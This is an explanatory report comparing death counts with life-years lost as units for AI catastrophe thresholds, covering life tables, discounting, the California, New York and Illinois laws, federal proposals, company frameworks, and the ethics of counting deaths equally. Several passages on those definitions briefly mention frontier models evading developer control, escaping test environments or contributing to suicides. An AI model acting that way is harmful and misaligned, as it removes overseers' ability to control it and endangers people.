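# Deaths or life-years lost: choosing the unit for counting AI catastrophe

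## How deaths, life-years and healthy life-years are counted

Researchers and governments measure the harm of a deadly event in several ways. The simplest is a death count, which counts each death equally, whatever the victim's age or health. Life-years lost, called "years of life lost" (YLL) in the health literature, is the sum of the remaining years each victim could have expected to live. Healthy life-years lost also includes the time survivors spend ill or injured, weighted by how bad their condition is. A bus crash that kills twenty schoolchildren causes as many deaths as a heatwave that kills twenty nursing-home residents, but far more lost life-years.

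The laws and company policies that define an AI catastrophe set a threshold of deaths or serious injuries, with no adjustment for age. Counting life-years instead could reverse the ranking of an AI-assisted epidemic that killed mostly old people and an infrastructure failure that killed mostly working-age adults, and could change which of them met the threshold.

*Different approaches to quantify years of life lost from COVID-19* (Ferenci, 2021) credits the epidemiologist William Haenszel with first counting lost years instead of deaths, in a mortality rate he proposed in 1950. The method became a standard tool of global health through the first Global Burden of Disease study, which the World Bank commissioned in 1992. Chris Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at the World Health Organization (WHO) led that study and estimated the effects of more than 100 diseases and injuries across eight regions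 of the world. They found that mental disorders and road accidents were among the leading causes of burden, alongside childhood diseases. *History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020) reports that the results surprised many health officials because they were used to death statistics.

### From ages at death to years lost

The formula is short:

YLL = Σ d(x) × e(x)

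Here d(x) is the number of people who died at age x, e(x) is the average number of years people of age x have left to live, and the sum runs over all ages. Dividing the sum by the total number of deaths gives life-years lost per death, which shows how young or old the victims were.

Deaths at each age are recorded, but remaining life expectancy has to be calculated with a life table. The US National Center for Health Statistics publishes one for every year, most recently *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026). It is a period table, meaning that it follows 100,000 imaginary newborns who face, at each age, the death rates that Americans of that age faced in 2024. It does not forecast changes in death rates, so if medicine keeps improving, today's 30-year-olds will on average live longer than the table implies. A cohort table avoids this problem by following real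 people born in one year until all of them have died, but it takes a lifetime of data to complete.

A life table is calculated entirely from the probability of dying at each age. For example, of the original 100,000 newborns, 58,997 are still alive at age 80. Their chance of dying before 81 is about 4.6%, so 2,723 die and 56,274 reach 81. Together, the 58,997 live about 57,635 person-years between the two birthdays. Adding the person-years lived at every later age brings the total after the 80th birthday to 552,320. Dividing that total by the 58,997 people who reached 80 gives a remaining life expectancy of 9.4 years.

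Life expectancy at birth in the same table is only 79.0 because it averages in people who die at 20 or 50, and an 80-year-old has already survived those risks. Turner, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, warn against subtracting age at death from life expectancy at birth. This shortcut only slightly understates the loss from a death at age 30 (49.0 years instead of 50.3), but at 80 it gives a loss of −1.0 years.

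By the same arithmetic, remaining life expectancy never reaches zero, because the average is positive as long as some of the people alive at a given age live a while longer. In the American table, 2,116 of the 100,000 reach their 100th birthday, and together they live another 4,709 person-years, an average of 2.2 years each. Ferenci puts remaining life expectancy at age 110 in Hungary at 1.46 years for men and 1.35 for women.

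Every death adds something to a life-year total, so even a population in which nothing unusual happens "loses" many years. Ferenci therefore compares the years lost per death with a norm that Marshall introduced, the average loss per death in a population that dies exactly as its life table predicts. For Hungary just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the norm was 11.1 years. A loss below the norm does not mean that the deaths were good for public health. Ferenci illustrates this with an example from Rubo and colleagues, in which a serial killer murders only people over 90 and the years lost per death would almost certainly fall below the norm.

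### Two events compared

Suppose event A kills ten older people and event B kills four younger ones. The sums below use the 2024 American life table for both sexes combined.

| Event | Ages at death | Expected remaining years, each | Life-years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | two people aged 72 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| A | three people aged 80 | 9.4 | 28.2 |
| A | three people aged 85 | 6.7 | 20.1 |
| A | two people aged 90 | 4.6 | 9.2 |
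| **A, total** | **10 deaths** | | **86.7** |
| B | one person aged 25 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| B | one person aged 30 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| B | one person aged 35 | 45.6 | 45.6 |
| B | one person aged 40 | 41.0 | 41.0 |
| **B, total** | **4 deaths** | | **191.9** |

Event A is two and a half times as bad as event B when measured by deaths, but event B is more than twice as bad when measured by life-years. The average victim lost 8.7 years in event A and 48.0 in event B, so event A would have had to kill about 22 people of the same mix of ages to match the life-years lost in event B's four deaths.

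These totals rest on choices that the formula leaves open, and some of the choices matter a good deal.

### Whose life table?

Arias and colleagues also publish separate tables by sex, race and Hispanic origin. If the four victims of event B were all American Indian or Alaska Native men, the loss calculated from their group's table would be 156.6 years. If they were all Asian women of the same ages, it would be 223.4 years. The second figure is over 40% higher only because American Indian and Alaska Native men already die younger on average.

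National tables would also make a life in a poorer country count for less than a life in a richer one, as Turner and colleagues point out. The Global Burden of Disease studies therefore use one reference table for everybody. For each age, the table now uses the longest remaining life expectancy that any country has recorded, with no distinction between men and women. For the latest edition, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (GBD 2023 Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators, 2025) calculated years lost by multiplying deaths at each age by the standard life expectancy at that age. Earlier editions had separate tables for the two sexes, with a life expectancy at birth of 80 years for males and 82.5 for females, according to *Mortality attributable to excess adiposity in England and Wales*.

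Moving from the American table to the reference table raises every total, but by different percentages. *Covid-19 related excess mortality*, which applies the reference table to several countries, gives 74 remaining years of life at age 15 and 25.7 at age 65, compared with 64.6 and 19.7 in the American table. The reference table adds about 15% to the life-years lost when a 15-year-old dies and about 30% when a 65-year-old dies. The younger death then counts for 2.9 times as much as the older one, down from 3.3.

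Which table is right depends on the question. A local table estimates how many years these people probably lost. The reference table measures how far each life fell short of the best survival seen in any population, and it gives deaths at the same age equal weight wherever the people lived. Turner and colleagues note that studies of whether a health program is worth its cost often use local tables, while global burden estimates use the reference table as standard.

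Death records often group ages into bands, and the choice of how many years to assign to each band can matter as much. *Covid-19 related excess mortality* used a single band for ages 15 to 64 and credited every death in it with 25.7 years, the figure for a 65-year-old, as a deliberate lower bound. This leaves out 48 years for a 15-year-old victim. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* treats the choice between single years of age and bands as mostly harmless, but notes that the effect is likely to grow if the last, open-ended band starts at a younger age. In Event A, for example, if the records had listed the victims only as "70 and over" and an analyst had given all ten the life expectancy of a 70-year-old, the total would have been 160 years instead of 86.7.

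### Cut-off ages

An older, simpler method uses a target age instead of a life table and counts the years by which each death fell short of it. The UK's Office for National Statistics has used 75. Elsewhere the limit has ranged from 60 to 85, often on questionable grounds, according to *Years of life lost due to infectious diseases in Poland*, which also objects that the method ignores any benefit to the oldest people. Age 70 is also common. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* reports the probability of dying before 70 for consistency with studies from WHO and two US health agencies, although the Global Burden of Disease framework counts any death before the standard life expectancy as premature.

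With a cut-off of 75, event B counts as 170 years lost and event A as 6, all of them from the two 72-year-olds. With a cut-off of 70, event B counts as 150 years lost and event A as zero, even though ten people died in it. A cut-off may be tolerable for tracking deaths in middle age that a health service ought to have prevented. But when it is used to measure how bad an event was, it in effect excludes some of the victims in advance, which the life-table method never does.

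### Discounting future years

Economists usually give a benefit less weight the later it arrives, and many of them treat years of life in the same way. If the value of a future year shrinks continuously at a rate r, then a loss of L years has a present value of

(1 − exp(−rL)) / r

Discounting at 3% a year reduces the 30-year-old's loss from 50.3 years to 26.0, but a 90-year-old's only from 4.6 to 4.3. Event A's total falls from 86.7 years to 75.0, and event B's from 191.9 to 101.3. Event B is still worse, but its total is now about a third higher than event A's instead of more than twice as high.

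The formula also caps the years counted for any death at 1/r. At a 3% rate, even a newborn's death counts for no more than 33.3 years. Raising the rate lowers the cap and brings the values of deaths at different ages closer together, so heavy discounting gives a result close to a simple death count. In the example, event A overtakes event B at a rate between 5% and 6%.

| Measure | Event A | Event B |
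|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 4 |
| Life-years lost, US table for 2024 | 86.7 | 191.9 |
| Years short of age 75 | 6 | 170 |
| Years short of age 70 | 0 | 150 |
| Life-years lost, discounted at 3% | 75.0 | 101.3 |
| Life-years lost, discounted at 6% | 65.6 | 62.7 |

The discount rates used in practice stop just short of that point. Turner and colleagues report that national guidelines generally recommend between 1.5% and 5% for health effects, and 3% is the usual international figure. Even 3% has a large effect when the victims are children. *The cost of child health inequalities in Aotearoa New Zealand* counts 5,210 life-years lost each year to avoidable deaths of Māori children. Discounting at 3% reduces that total to 2,005, and discounting at 8% reduces it to 831.

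Whether to discount health at all is disputed. One argument for doing so is that if money is discounted and health is not, a health program can look better the longer people put off paying for it. This is a reason to discount when deciding what to fund and when, but it is much less clear why it should affect a judgment of how bad an event was, since there is no spending to postpone. In the 1990s, the Global Burden of Disease studies discounted future years and applied age weights, which gave less value to years lived in childhood and old age. They dropped both practices starting with the 2010 edition. In its current guidance on cost-effectiveness, WHO asks analysts to show results with health discounted at 0% and at 3%.

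The ages in events A and B are far apart by design, and real comparisons are often less sensitive to the counting method. *Rural-urban differentials of premature mortality burden in south-west China* found the same final ranking without adjustments as with 3% discounting and age weights.

### Healthy life-years: the DALY and the QALY

Counting life-years lost leaves out harm to people who survive, so an event that blinds a thousand people but kills nobody scores zero. Health researchers have two main units that also count illness and injury.

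The first Global Burden of Disease study introduced the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY. One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. Total DALYs are the life-years lost to early death plus the "years lived with disability" among people who are ill or injured. For a short illness, years lived with disability are the number of cases times the duration in years times a disability weight, which runs from 0 for perfect health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead. If 1,000 people spend 73 days (a fifth of a year) with a condition of weight 0.1, the loss is 20 DALYs, about as many as one death at 65 adds on the American table. The current weights come from surveys that asked the public which of two imaginary people was healthier. The GBD 2023 collaborators estimate that the world lost 2.80 billion years of healthy life in 2023.

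The quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, is older, dating from the early 1970s. It counts the health that people have, or that a treatment gives them, rather than the health they lose. One QALY is a year in full health. A year in worse health counts for a fraction, so ten years at a quality score of 0.7 make 7 QALYs. The scores usually reflect the preferences of a particular country's population, whereas disability weights are meant to be the same everywhere.

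The two units also count deaths differently. The DALY counts each year lost to death in full, whatever the person's health beforehand, while a QALY calculation scales those years by the health the person could have expected. The scaling is substantial even for a whole population. Turner and colleagues cite English figures in which life expectancy at birth is 79.67 years for men and 83.33 for women. Adjusting for quality reduces these to 68.21 and 68.24, which nearly eliminates women's lead of more than three and a half years.

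## What current AI catastrophe thresholds count

Three American states have written an AI catastrophe threshold into law, and all three set it at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Two federal proposals use the same numbers. Companies and researchers have set different thresholds, including one study that set it at more than a million deaths.

### The definition in state law

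California set the first of these thresholds in SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025. The law applies to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for assessing and limiting "catastrophic risk". According to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for the bill's hearing that September, the bill defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property.

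The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model did at least one of three things: gave expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted with no meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as lost property, and the definition excludes harm from information that people could have found in much the same form elsewhere.

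Companies mostly apply this threshold to forecasts of harm. California sets a far lower threshold for reporting harm that has already happened. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person dies or is injured as a result, the developer has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, with amendments that brought it close to California's law. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* found the two definitions of catastrophic risk identical. The Illinois legislature sent a similar bill, SB 315, to the governor in June 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion for a single incident. The amended New York law and the Illinois law both take effect on January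 1, 2027, so in December 2026 only California's threshold is in force.

Summaries often shorten the number to "50+", but the California text has "more than 50". The smallest catastrophe therefore has 51 casualties.

### From 100 to 50

SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, referred to "mass casualties" without giving a number and set its money threshold at $500 million. In July 2025, SB 53's threshold was more than 100 people or more than $1 billion, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it that June, also used 100. By the time of California's September amendments, SB 53's casualty number was 50.

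The committee's September analysis lists more than a dozen changes that the bill's author had made to answer opponents. Nearly all of them narrow the bill, for example by covering fewer companies, reducing fines and removing audits. The list does not include the halving of the casualty threshold, which widens the bill.

Two other edits narrowed the same definition, and they may matter more than the change in threshold from 100 deaths to 50. The July draft counted harm from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the final law counts only harm from a single incident. Suppose someone used a frontier model to make a nerve agent and released it in five cities over a year, killing 30 people each time. Under the July draft, the 150 deaths would have counted together as one scheme, well over the threshold of 100. Under the final wording, a lawyer could argue that there were five incidents,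 each below the threshold of 50.

The other edit narrowed the coverage of cyberattacks. The July text included any that a model would "conduct or assist in", but the final text includes only those a model carries out with no meaningful human oversight. A human hacker who shuts down a hospital network with a model's help could cause hundreds of deaths without meeting the definition, while a human terrorist who gets expert-level help with a pathogen would meet it with 51 victims. The cause of a biological or infrastructure harm can therefore determine whether it qualifies, regardless of the unit used to count victims.

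California has no routine way of revisiting the number. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

### Federal proposals

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The bill text, published by Trahan's office as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), repeats California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The bill tracker LegiScan lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*, 2026).

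The AI company Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published on October 16, 2026. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

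Anthropic's draft uses California's thresholds for a different purpose. In California, a company must describe a risk that crosses them and explain how it manages that risk. In Anthropic's draft, crossing them is a condition for stopping a product, and the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, as TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) explains. TechSpot also mocked the thresholds, remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently "isn't really a problem". That is a fair criticism of a bill that sets when the government may act. It has less force against a disclosure law, because a company that sees a risk of 49 deaths can hardly be sure the number would not be 60.

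Most of the criticism was about other things. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves, that the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and that the department could never set standards for what counts as a safe model. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, who said the draft put existing company proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. Cimino also promised to revise the wording on preemption, the part of the draft that would override state law. As Hashim describes them, both federal bills would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. If either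 passed as written, the state thresholds would no longer apply, but federal law would still use the number 50.

Senate Democrats have so far avoided setting a numerical threshold. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published a framework on October 7, 2026 that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm. Its passage on catastrophic risks, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), lists AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, and AI that improves itself or escapes its test environment, but gives no count of deaths or dollars. The European Union's AI Act also sets no casualty figure, and defines systemic risk by significant effects on such things as public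 health and safety.

### Company and research definitions

OpenAI has two sets of thresholds. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on the most serious risks, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The systemic risks it covers include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. OpenAI wrote in the new document that it would keep using the older framework and that the two might define catastrophic risk differently. The older framework's thresholds are at least 20 times higher for deaths and 100 times higher for dollar losses.

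The newer framework also differs from the law it is meant to satisfy. California counts deaths and serious injuries together, while OpenAI's sentence mentions only fatalities. An attack that killed 10 people and seriously injured 60 would exceed California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This is probably loose drafting, since OpenAI states elsewhere in the document that "systemic" risks include everything California calls catastrophic. The opening summary of the committee's own analysis also omits injuries, referring only to "more than 50 deaths".

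In practice, OpenAI sorts models into tiers by what they can do, rather than predicting how many people a model might kill and comparing the result with 50. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons when it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known threat. The casualty figure indicates how bad an outcome the company has in mind, but its staff test models against the tiers. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework worked in much the same way. It described capabilities that could lead to harm at "severe scale" and put no number of deaths in those descriptions. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, did give thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe.

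A 2026 Delphi study, a type of survey in which experts revise their answers after seeing the group's, set the threshold higher still, at more than one million deaths. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) graded harms by severity level instead of setting a single threshold.

The highest of these thresholds is 20,000 times the lowest. An attack on the scale of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, would be almost sixty times the state threshold, roughly match the Preparedness Framework's "thousands", and reach 0.3% of the Delphi figure. The thresholds differ partly because they serve different purposes. A law that requires paperwork can set a low threshold because a false alarm does little harm, while a research scale needs a high top level to separate very bad outcomes from the worst ones. This explanation fits Anthropic's draft less well,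 because the draft attaches the low number to the most drastic remedy and relies on the word "imminent" and a court hearing to keep that remedy rare.

### Money per casualty

Dividing each text's money figure by its casualty figure gives an implied price.

| Threshold | Casualties | Money | Money per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | more than 100 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion | $10 million |
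| SB 53 as signed, RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft (proposals) | more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | more than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | more than 50 deaths | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | thousands of deaths or grave injuries | hundreds of billions of dollars | very roughly $100 million |
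| Delphi study, 2026 | more than one million deaths | about $100 billion | $100,000 |

If the last column showed what each group thinks a life is worth, California would value a life 200 times as highly as the Delphi study does, and OpenAI would have two values that differ about fivefold. US agencies do put a price on reducing the risk of death. This price, the value per statistical life, is the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one expected death avoided. The agencies' figures are mostly a little above $10 million, so California's $20 million is roughly comparable, and the Delphi figure is about a hundredth of theirs.

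But the thresholds join deaths and property damage with "or" instead of adding them together, so they don't set a price per death. For example, an incident that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property is not a catastrophe under SB 53, because it falls short of both thresholds. At $20 million per death, the total loss would be $1.7 billion, far over the damage threshold. If the legislature had meant to trade lives against dollars at a fixed rate, it would have set a single threshold for the combined loss.

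The bill's history also suggests that its casualty and money figures were not meant to set a price on a life. Between July and September 2025, the implied price doubled from $10 million to $20 million because the casualty figure halved and the money figure didn't change. California's legislators are unlikely to have doubled their valuation of a life over one summer without remarking on it. The law also counts deaths and serious injuries toward the same figure, so a literal reading would value them equally, which no agency does. The simplest explanation is that each figure is a round number for a different kind of disaster. An attack with a pathogen would probably reach the casualty figure first, while an attack on banks or power companies would probably reach the money figure first.

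### What the count leaves out

Under the state laws, an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is as much a catastrophe as one that kills 51, or 5,000. The DALY uses disability weights to weigh injuries against deaths, but neither the state laws nor the federal proposals include anything similar in their thresholds.

The single-incident rule leaves out harm that builds up from many small events. If a popular chatbot contributed to 300 suicides over a year, each death would most naturally count as a separate incident, so the deaths would not be added together. Delayed or scattered deaths probably still count if they result from one event. An engineered virus might take two years to kill most of its victims, but all of those deaths would result from one release.

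California's definition also leaves out accidents. Suppose a model that manages drug orders for a chain of hospitals makes an error and 500 patients die. The event would not count, whatever the death toll, because the model did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and an unintended error is not murder or assault.

Age makes no difference to the count either. Fifty-one deaths exceed California's threshold whether the victims are 25 or 90, although the younger group would lose about twelve times as many years of life, based on the 2024 US life table. Injuries also count the same at any age, though a 25-year-old who goes blind will probably live with blindness for decades longer than a 90-year-old.

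## The case for counting every death equally

Some philosophers think it is right to count deaths without regard to age. They accept that a younger victim loses more time, but hold that each victim loses everything they had, and that a public measure should not rank those losses.

### Harris's argument

Much of the debate goes back to John Harris's *The Value of Life* (1985). Harris, a British philosopher, imagines a hospital with one free place for kidney dialysis and two patients who need it: a 70-year-old widower with no friends, and a 40-year-old woman with three young children, a husband and a career. Many people would save the mother. Harris's "anti-ageist argument" is that both should have an equal chance. It runs roughly as follows:

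1. Everyone who wants to go on living has something to lose, namely the rest of their life.
2. Hardly anyone knows how long that will be. At 17 or at 70 the future is open-ended, and people want all of it.
3. Killing people, or leaving them to die, wrongs them because it frustrates their wish to go on living.
4. An old person can have this wish as strongly as a young one.
5. An early death therefore does both the same injustice, however many years each had left.

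Uncertainty about how long people will live makes the argument easier to accept, but Harris doesn't think the argument depends on it. Someone who knows they have little time left may treasure that time because it is all they have.

Harris imagines a fire in a lecture theatre full of students aged 17 to 55, where rescuers cannot reach everyone. He thinks most people would find it invidious to rescue the youngest first, though he admits that intuitions shift when the choice is between a newborn and a 90-year-old. In another example, a cancer patient with six months to live is hurt in an accident, and rescuers pass over the patient because of the prognosis, using one misfortune to justify another.

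Numbers still matter when everyone has an equal claim to be saved. Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, reports that Harris has consistently held that rescuers should save as many people as they can, because leaving out an extra person would treat that person's life as worth nothing. This view counts each person as one, as a death count does.

The step from "each loses everything" to "each loses the same" is open to challenge. If a fraud wipes out the savings of two people, one with $1,000 and the other with $1 million, both have lost everything, but few would call the losses equal. Harris would answer that the worth of a life to the person living it can't be determined from the number of years left. That may be so, but it doesn't show that the number of years makes no difference.

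Holm also finds it unclear whether Harris infers equal injustice from the equal value of lives, or the reverse. This matters for a catastrophe threshold, which measures how bad an event would be, whereas Harris was deciding whom to save. If his basic idea is that everyone has an equal claim to rescue, someone could accept it and still think that a 25-year-old who dies has lost more than a 90-year-old.

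### Murder law and age discrimination

Criminal law seems to support the equal count. Killing a 90-year-old is murder just as killing a 20-year-old is, and it is no defense that the victim had only weeks to live. When American law considers the victim's age, it often does so to protect the old as well as the young. The federal death penalty statute, for example, lists a victim's particular vulnerability due to old age, youth or infirmity as a reason for a harsher sentence. The argument is that if the state protects every life equally against murderers, it should also count every life equally when it decides which dangers are catastrophic.

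A murder conviction, however, reflects the wrong the killer did, and only loosely the size of the victim's loss. When American courts measure loss, in wrongful-death suits, they don't treat all deaths alike. Compensation depends largely on the victim's lost earnings, according to Kniesner and Viscusi's *A Tale of the Tails* (2024). Retirees therefore tend to have smaller claims, and awards for babies who die in childbirth are quite low. Hardly anyone would want a catastrophe threshold to copy that rule, but it shows that the law can protect people equally against killing while measuring their losses unequally.

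The constitutional guarantee of equal protection gives weaker support for counting every death equally than its name suggests. In 1976 the US Supreme Court upheld a Massachusetts law that required state police officers to retire at 50. It held that rules based on age need only a rational basis, a much easier test to meet than the one for rules based on race, so a threshold measured in life-years would probably pass.

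Critics can object to counting life-years as morally discriminatory whether or not courts would allow it. By Kniesner and Viscusi's figures, a 75-year-old has 30% of the remaining life expectancy of a 40-year-old, and an 85-year-old has 16%. A measure that weighted deaths by remaining life expectancy would count six deaths at 85 as slightly less than one at 40. Critics say this values a whole class of citizens less for something they cannot change.

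Defenders of life-years reply that age differs from race or sex because everyone who lives long enough passes through every age. A rule that favors the young treats people the same over their whole lives, even though it treats a 30-year-old and an 80-year-old differently on any given day. This is a good reply for a rule that has been in force for generations, but it is weaker for people who are already 80 when the rule begins, since they never benefited from it when they were young.

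### One month or fifty years

Suppose two people are dying after a poison attack and the hospital has one dose of the antidote. With the dose, one would live another month and the other another 50 years. Giving it to the second person would save 600 times as many life-years. By the anti-ageist argument, though, the two have equal claims to the dose and the hospital should toss a coin, which most people will find very hard to accept.

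Harris tests the argument on similar cases. In one, a dialysis patient would gain six months and another would gain ten years. In another, one drug would give a month each to the 120,000 people who die of cancer every year, and a second drug, for the same cost, would give ten years each to 1,000 people. Harris calls such cases "an embarrassment" for the anti-ageist argument, because most people's reactions to them suggest that extra years matter.

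Counting life-years also has odd results, according to Harris. If 70 is a full life, it means saving one 15-year-old (55 years) over two 45-year-olds (50 years between them), which Harris thinks discounts the hopes of middle-aged people. Counting years can also favor tiny benefits. If the first drug, which gives each person one month, reached 121,000 people, it would add 121,000 months of life against the second drug's 120,000, so a strict count of years would favor the first drug.

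This is a problem for anyone who simply adds up years. It doesn't do much to support counting people, though, since that favors the one-month drug by about 120 to 1. In this example, people seem to care about how much each patient gains, and neither total measures that.

Harris also argues that in a stable population, saving lives adds no life-years to the world's total, because new people replace those who die. But this objection would apply equally to counting deaths, since everyone dies once and saving lives does not reduce the final number of deaths.

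Harris considers a more promising reply, that a final month may be worth little to the person who gets it, but he doesn't rely on it. A prisoner whose execution is moved from tomorrow to next month would hardly be overjoyed, and most plans make sense only with an open future. But some people would use the month to finish a task or settle their affairs, and Harris thinks it would be unjust to put other people's view of the month's value above theirs.

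Age could also serve as a tie-breaker. In 1985 Harris allowed this only when two people want equally to live and one has already had a normal lifespan (a "fair innings") but the other hasn't. The one who hasn't should then get the treatment. This rule settles the poisoning case if the person with a month left is 85, but if that person is a 25-year-old with terminal cancer, the hospital would still have to toss a coin.

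A broader tie-breaker would favor the group with more years remaining whenever the groups are equal in size. It gives the answer most people want in the poisoning case. But if there were two patients with a month to live, the hospital would have to save them and let the person with 50 years left die. It is hard to see why remaining years should matter when the numbers of people are equal but not at all when they differ by one.

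Holm recounts that Harris later gave up even the limited exception and adopted a strict principle of age indifference, which is named in the title of his 2005 article, *The age-indifference principle and equality*. The strict principle is more consistent, but it leaves the coin toss in place.

Holm's main objections concern budgets. Harris held that a society should find the money to save everyone in immediate danger, except in something like a massive, unforeseen disaster. Holm doubts that any existing society could do this, and points out that Harris's theory gives no way to weigh life-saving against schools or pain relief. The theory shows at most that lives have equal value, not how large that value is.

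Holm also questions whether anyone can count how many times a life has been saved. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people worked in shifts to pump air by hand into the lungs of patients who could not breathe. Each new shift arguably saved the same patient again. A death count largely avoids this puzzle because a person can die only once. But it doesn't distinguish a death that a disaster brought forward by decades from one it brought forward by a day.

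### The same dispute in money

Government agencies face a version of this dispute whenever they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They usually start from the value per statistical life (VSL). Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $12 million, and the cut would prevent one death among them on average, so the VSL is $12 million. Kniesner and Viscusi draw about the same figure from American studies of how much extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs.

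An agency can apply the $12 million to every death prevented, or it can convert the sum into a value per statistical life-year (VSLY). Suppose the $12 million describes people aged 40, who have 41.0 years left on the 2024 US life table. Dividing by 41.0 gives about $293,000 a year. Discounting the later years at 3% first shrinks the 41.0 years to 23.4, which makes each discounted year worth about $513,000. If an agency then holds the yearly value constant at every age, the value of preventing a death depends heavily on who would have died:

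| Age | Years left | Same VSL for all | Constant VSLY, years discounted at 3% | Constant VSLY, no discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 55.0 | $12.0 million | $13.7 million | $16.1 million |
| 40 | 41.0 | $12.0 million | $12.0 million | $12.0 million |
| 80 | 9.4 | $12.0 million | $4.1 million | $2.8 million |

A $600 million rule that prevents 100 deaths among 80-year-olds would easily pass under the first method and fail under the other two. James Hammitt, an economist at Harvard, has shown that at most one of the common yardsticks can stay constant with age, and that probably none does. *Valuing Mortality Risk*, from the Center for Health Decision Science, reports that with realistic health measures, the choice of method can change the result by as much as a factor of ten.

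### The "senior death discount"

In 2000, Canada began setting the value of a statistical life (VSL) for people over 65 at 25% below the figure for everyone else. The European Commission recommended in 2001 that the value fall with age, according to Resources' *Mortality Risk Valuation and Age*. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed in its analysis of Clear Skies, the Bush administration's plan to cut air pollution. In one set of estimates, it used $3.7 million for younger people and $2.3 million for those over 70, according to Reason's *Cost of Living* (2003).

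The discount made a large difference because most of the people the plan would save were old. Kniesner and Viscusi, who put the cut-off at 65, give EPA's main estimate as 7,900 fewer deaths a year, 6,000 of them among people aged 65 and over. The discount reduced the benefit to the older group from $36.6 billion, calculated with one value for everybody, to $23.1 billion.

Opponents called it the "senior death discount", and some wore stickers advertising 37% off. The Los Angeles Times' *Placing Lower Value on Senior Lives Stirs Anger* (2003) reported that a study for a rule on snowmobile pollution had used the same discount. *Is the Price Right?* (Herz-Roiphe, 2010) recounts that EPA's administrator, Christie Whitman, was then touring the country to hear from older people about the environment and met protests at every stop. At the last stop, in Baltimore on May 7, 2003, Whitman announced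 that the agency would not use age-adjusted analysis in its decisions. She also said that it never had, according to a news report republished by Global Action on Aging.

The discount rested on weak evidence, a 1982 British survey by Michael Jones-Lee which suggested that older people would pay less for safety. Researchers at the think tank Resources for the Future could not reproduce the result in the United States in 2002, and Jones-Lee told the Miami Herald that he would not defend the old figure. The Center for Effective Government's *Graham Advises Agencies on Valuing Lives of Seniors* quotes a May 30 memo in which John Graham, the White House official in charge of reviewing regulations, explained that he had told EPA to stop using the discount. Graham still wanted agencies to report the life-years a rule would save alongside the number of lives.

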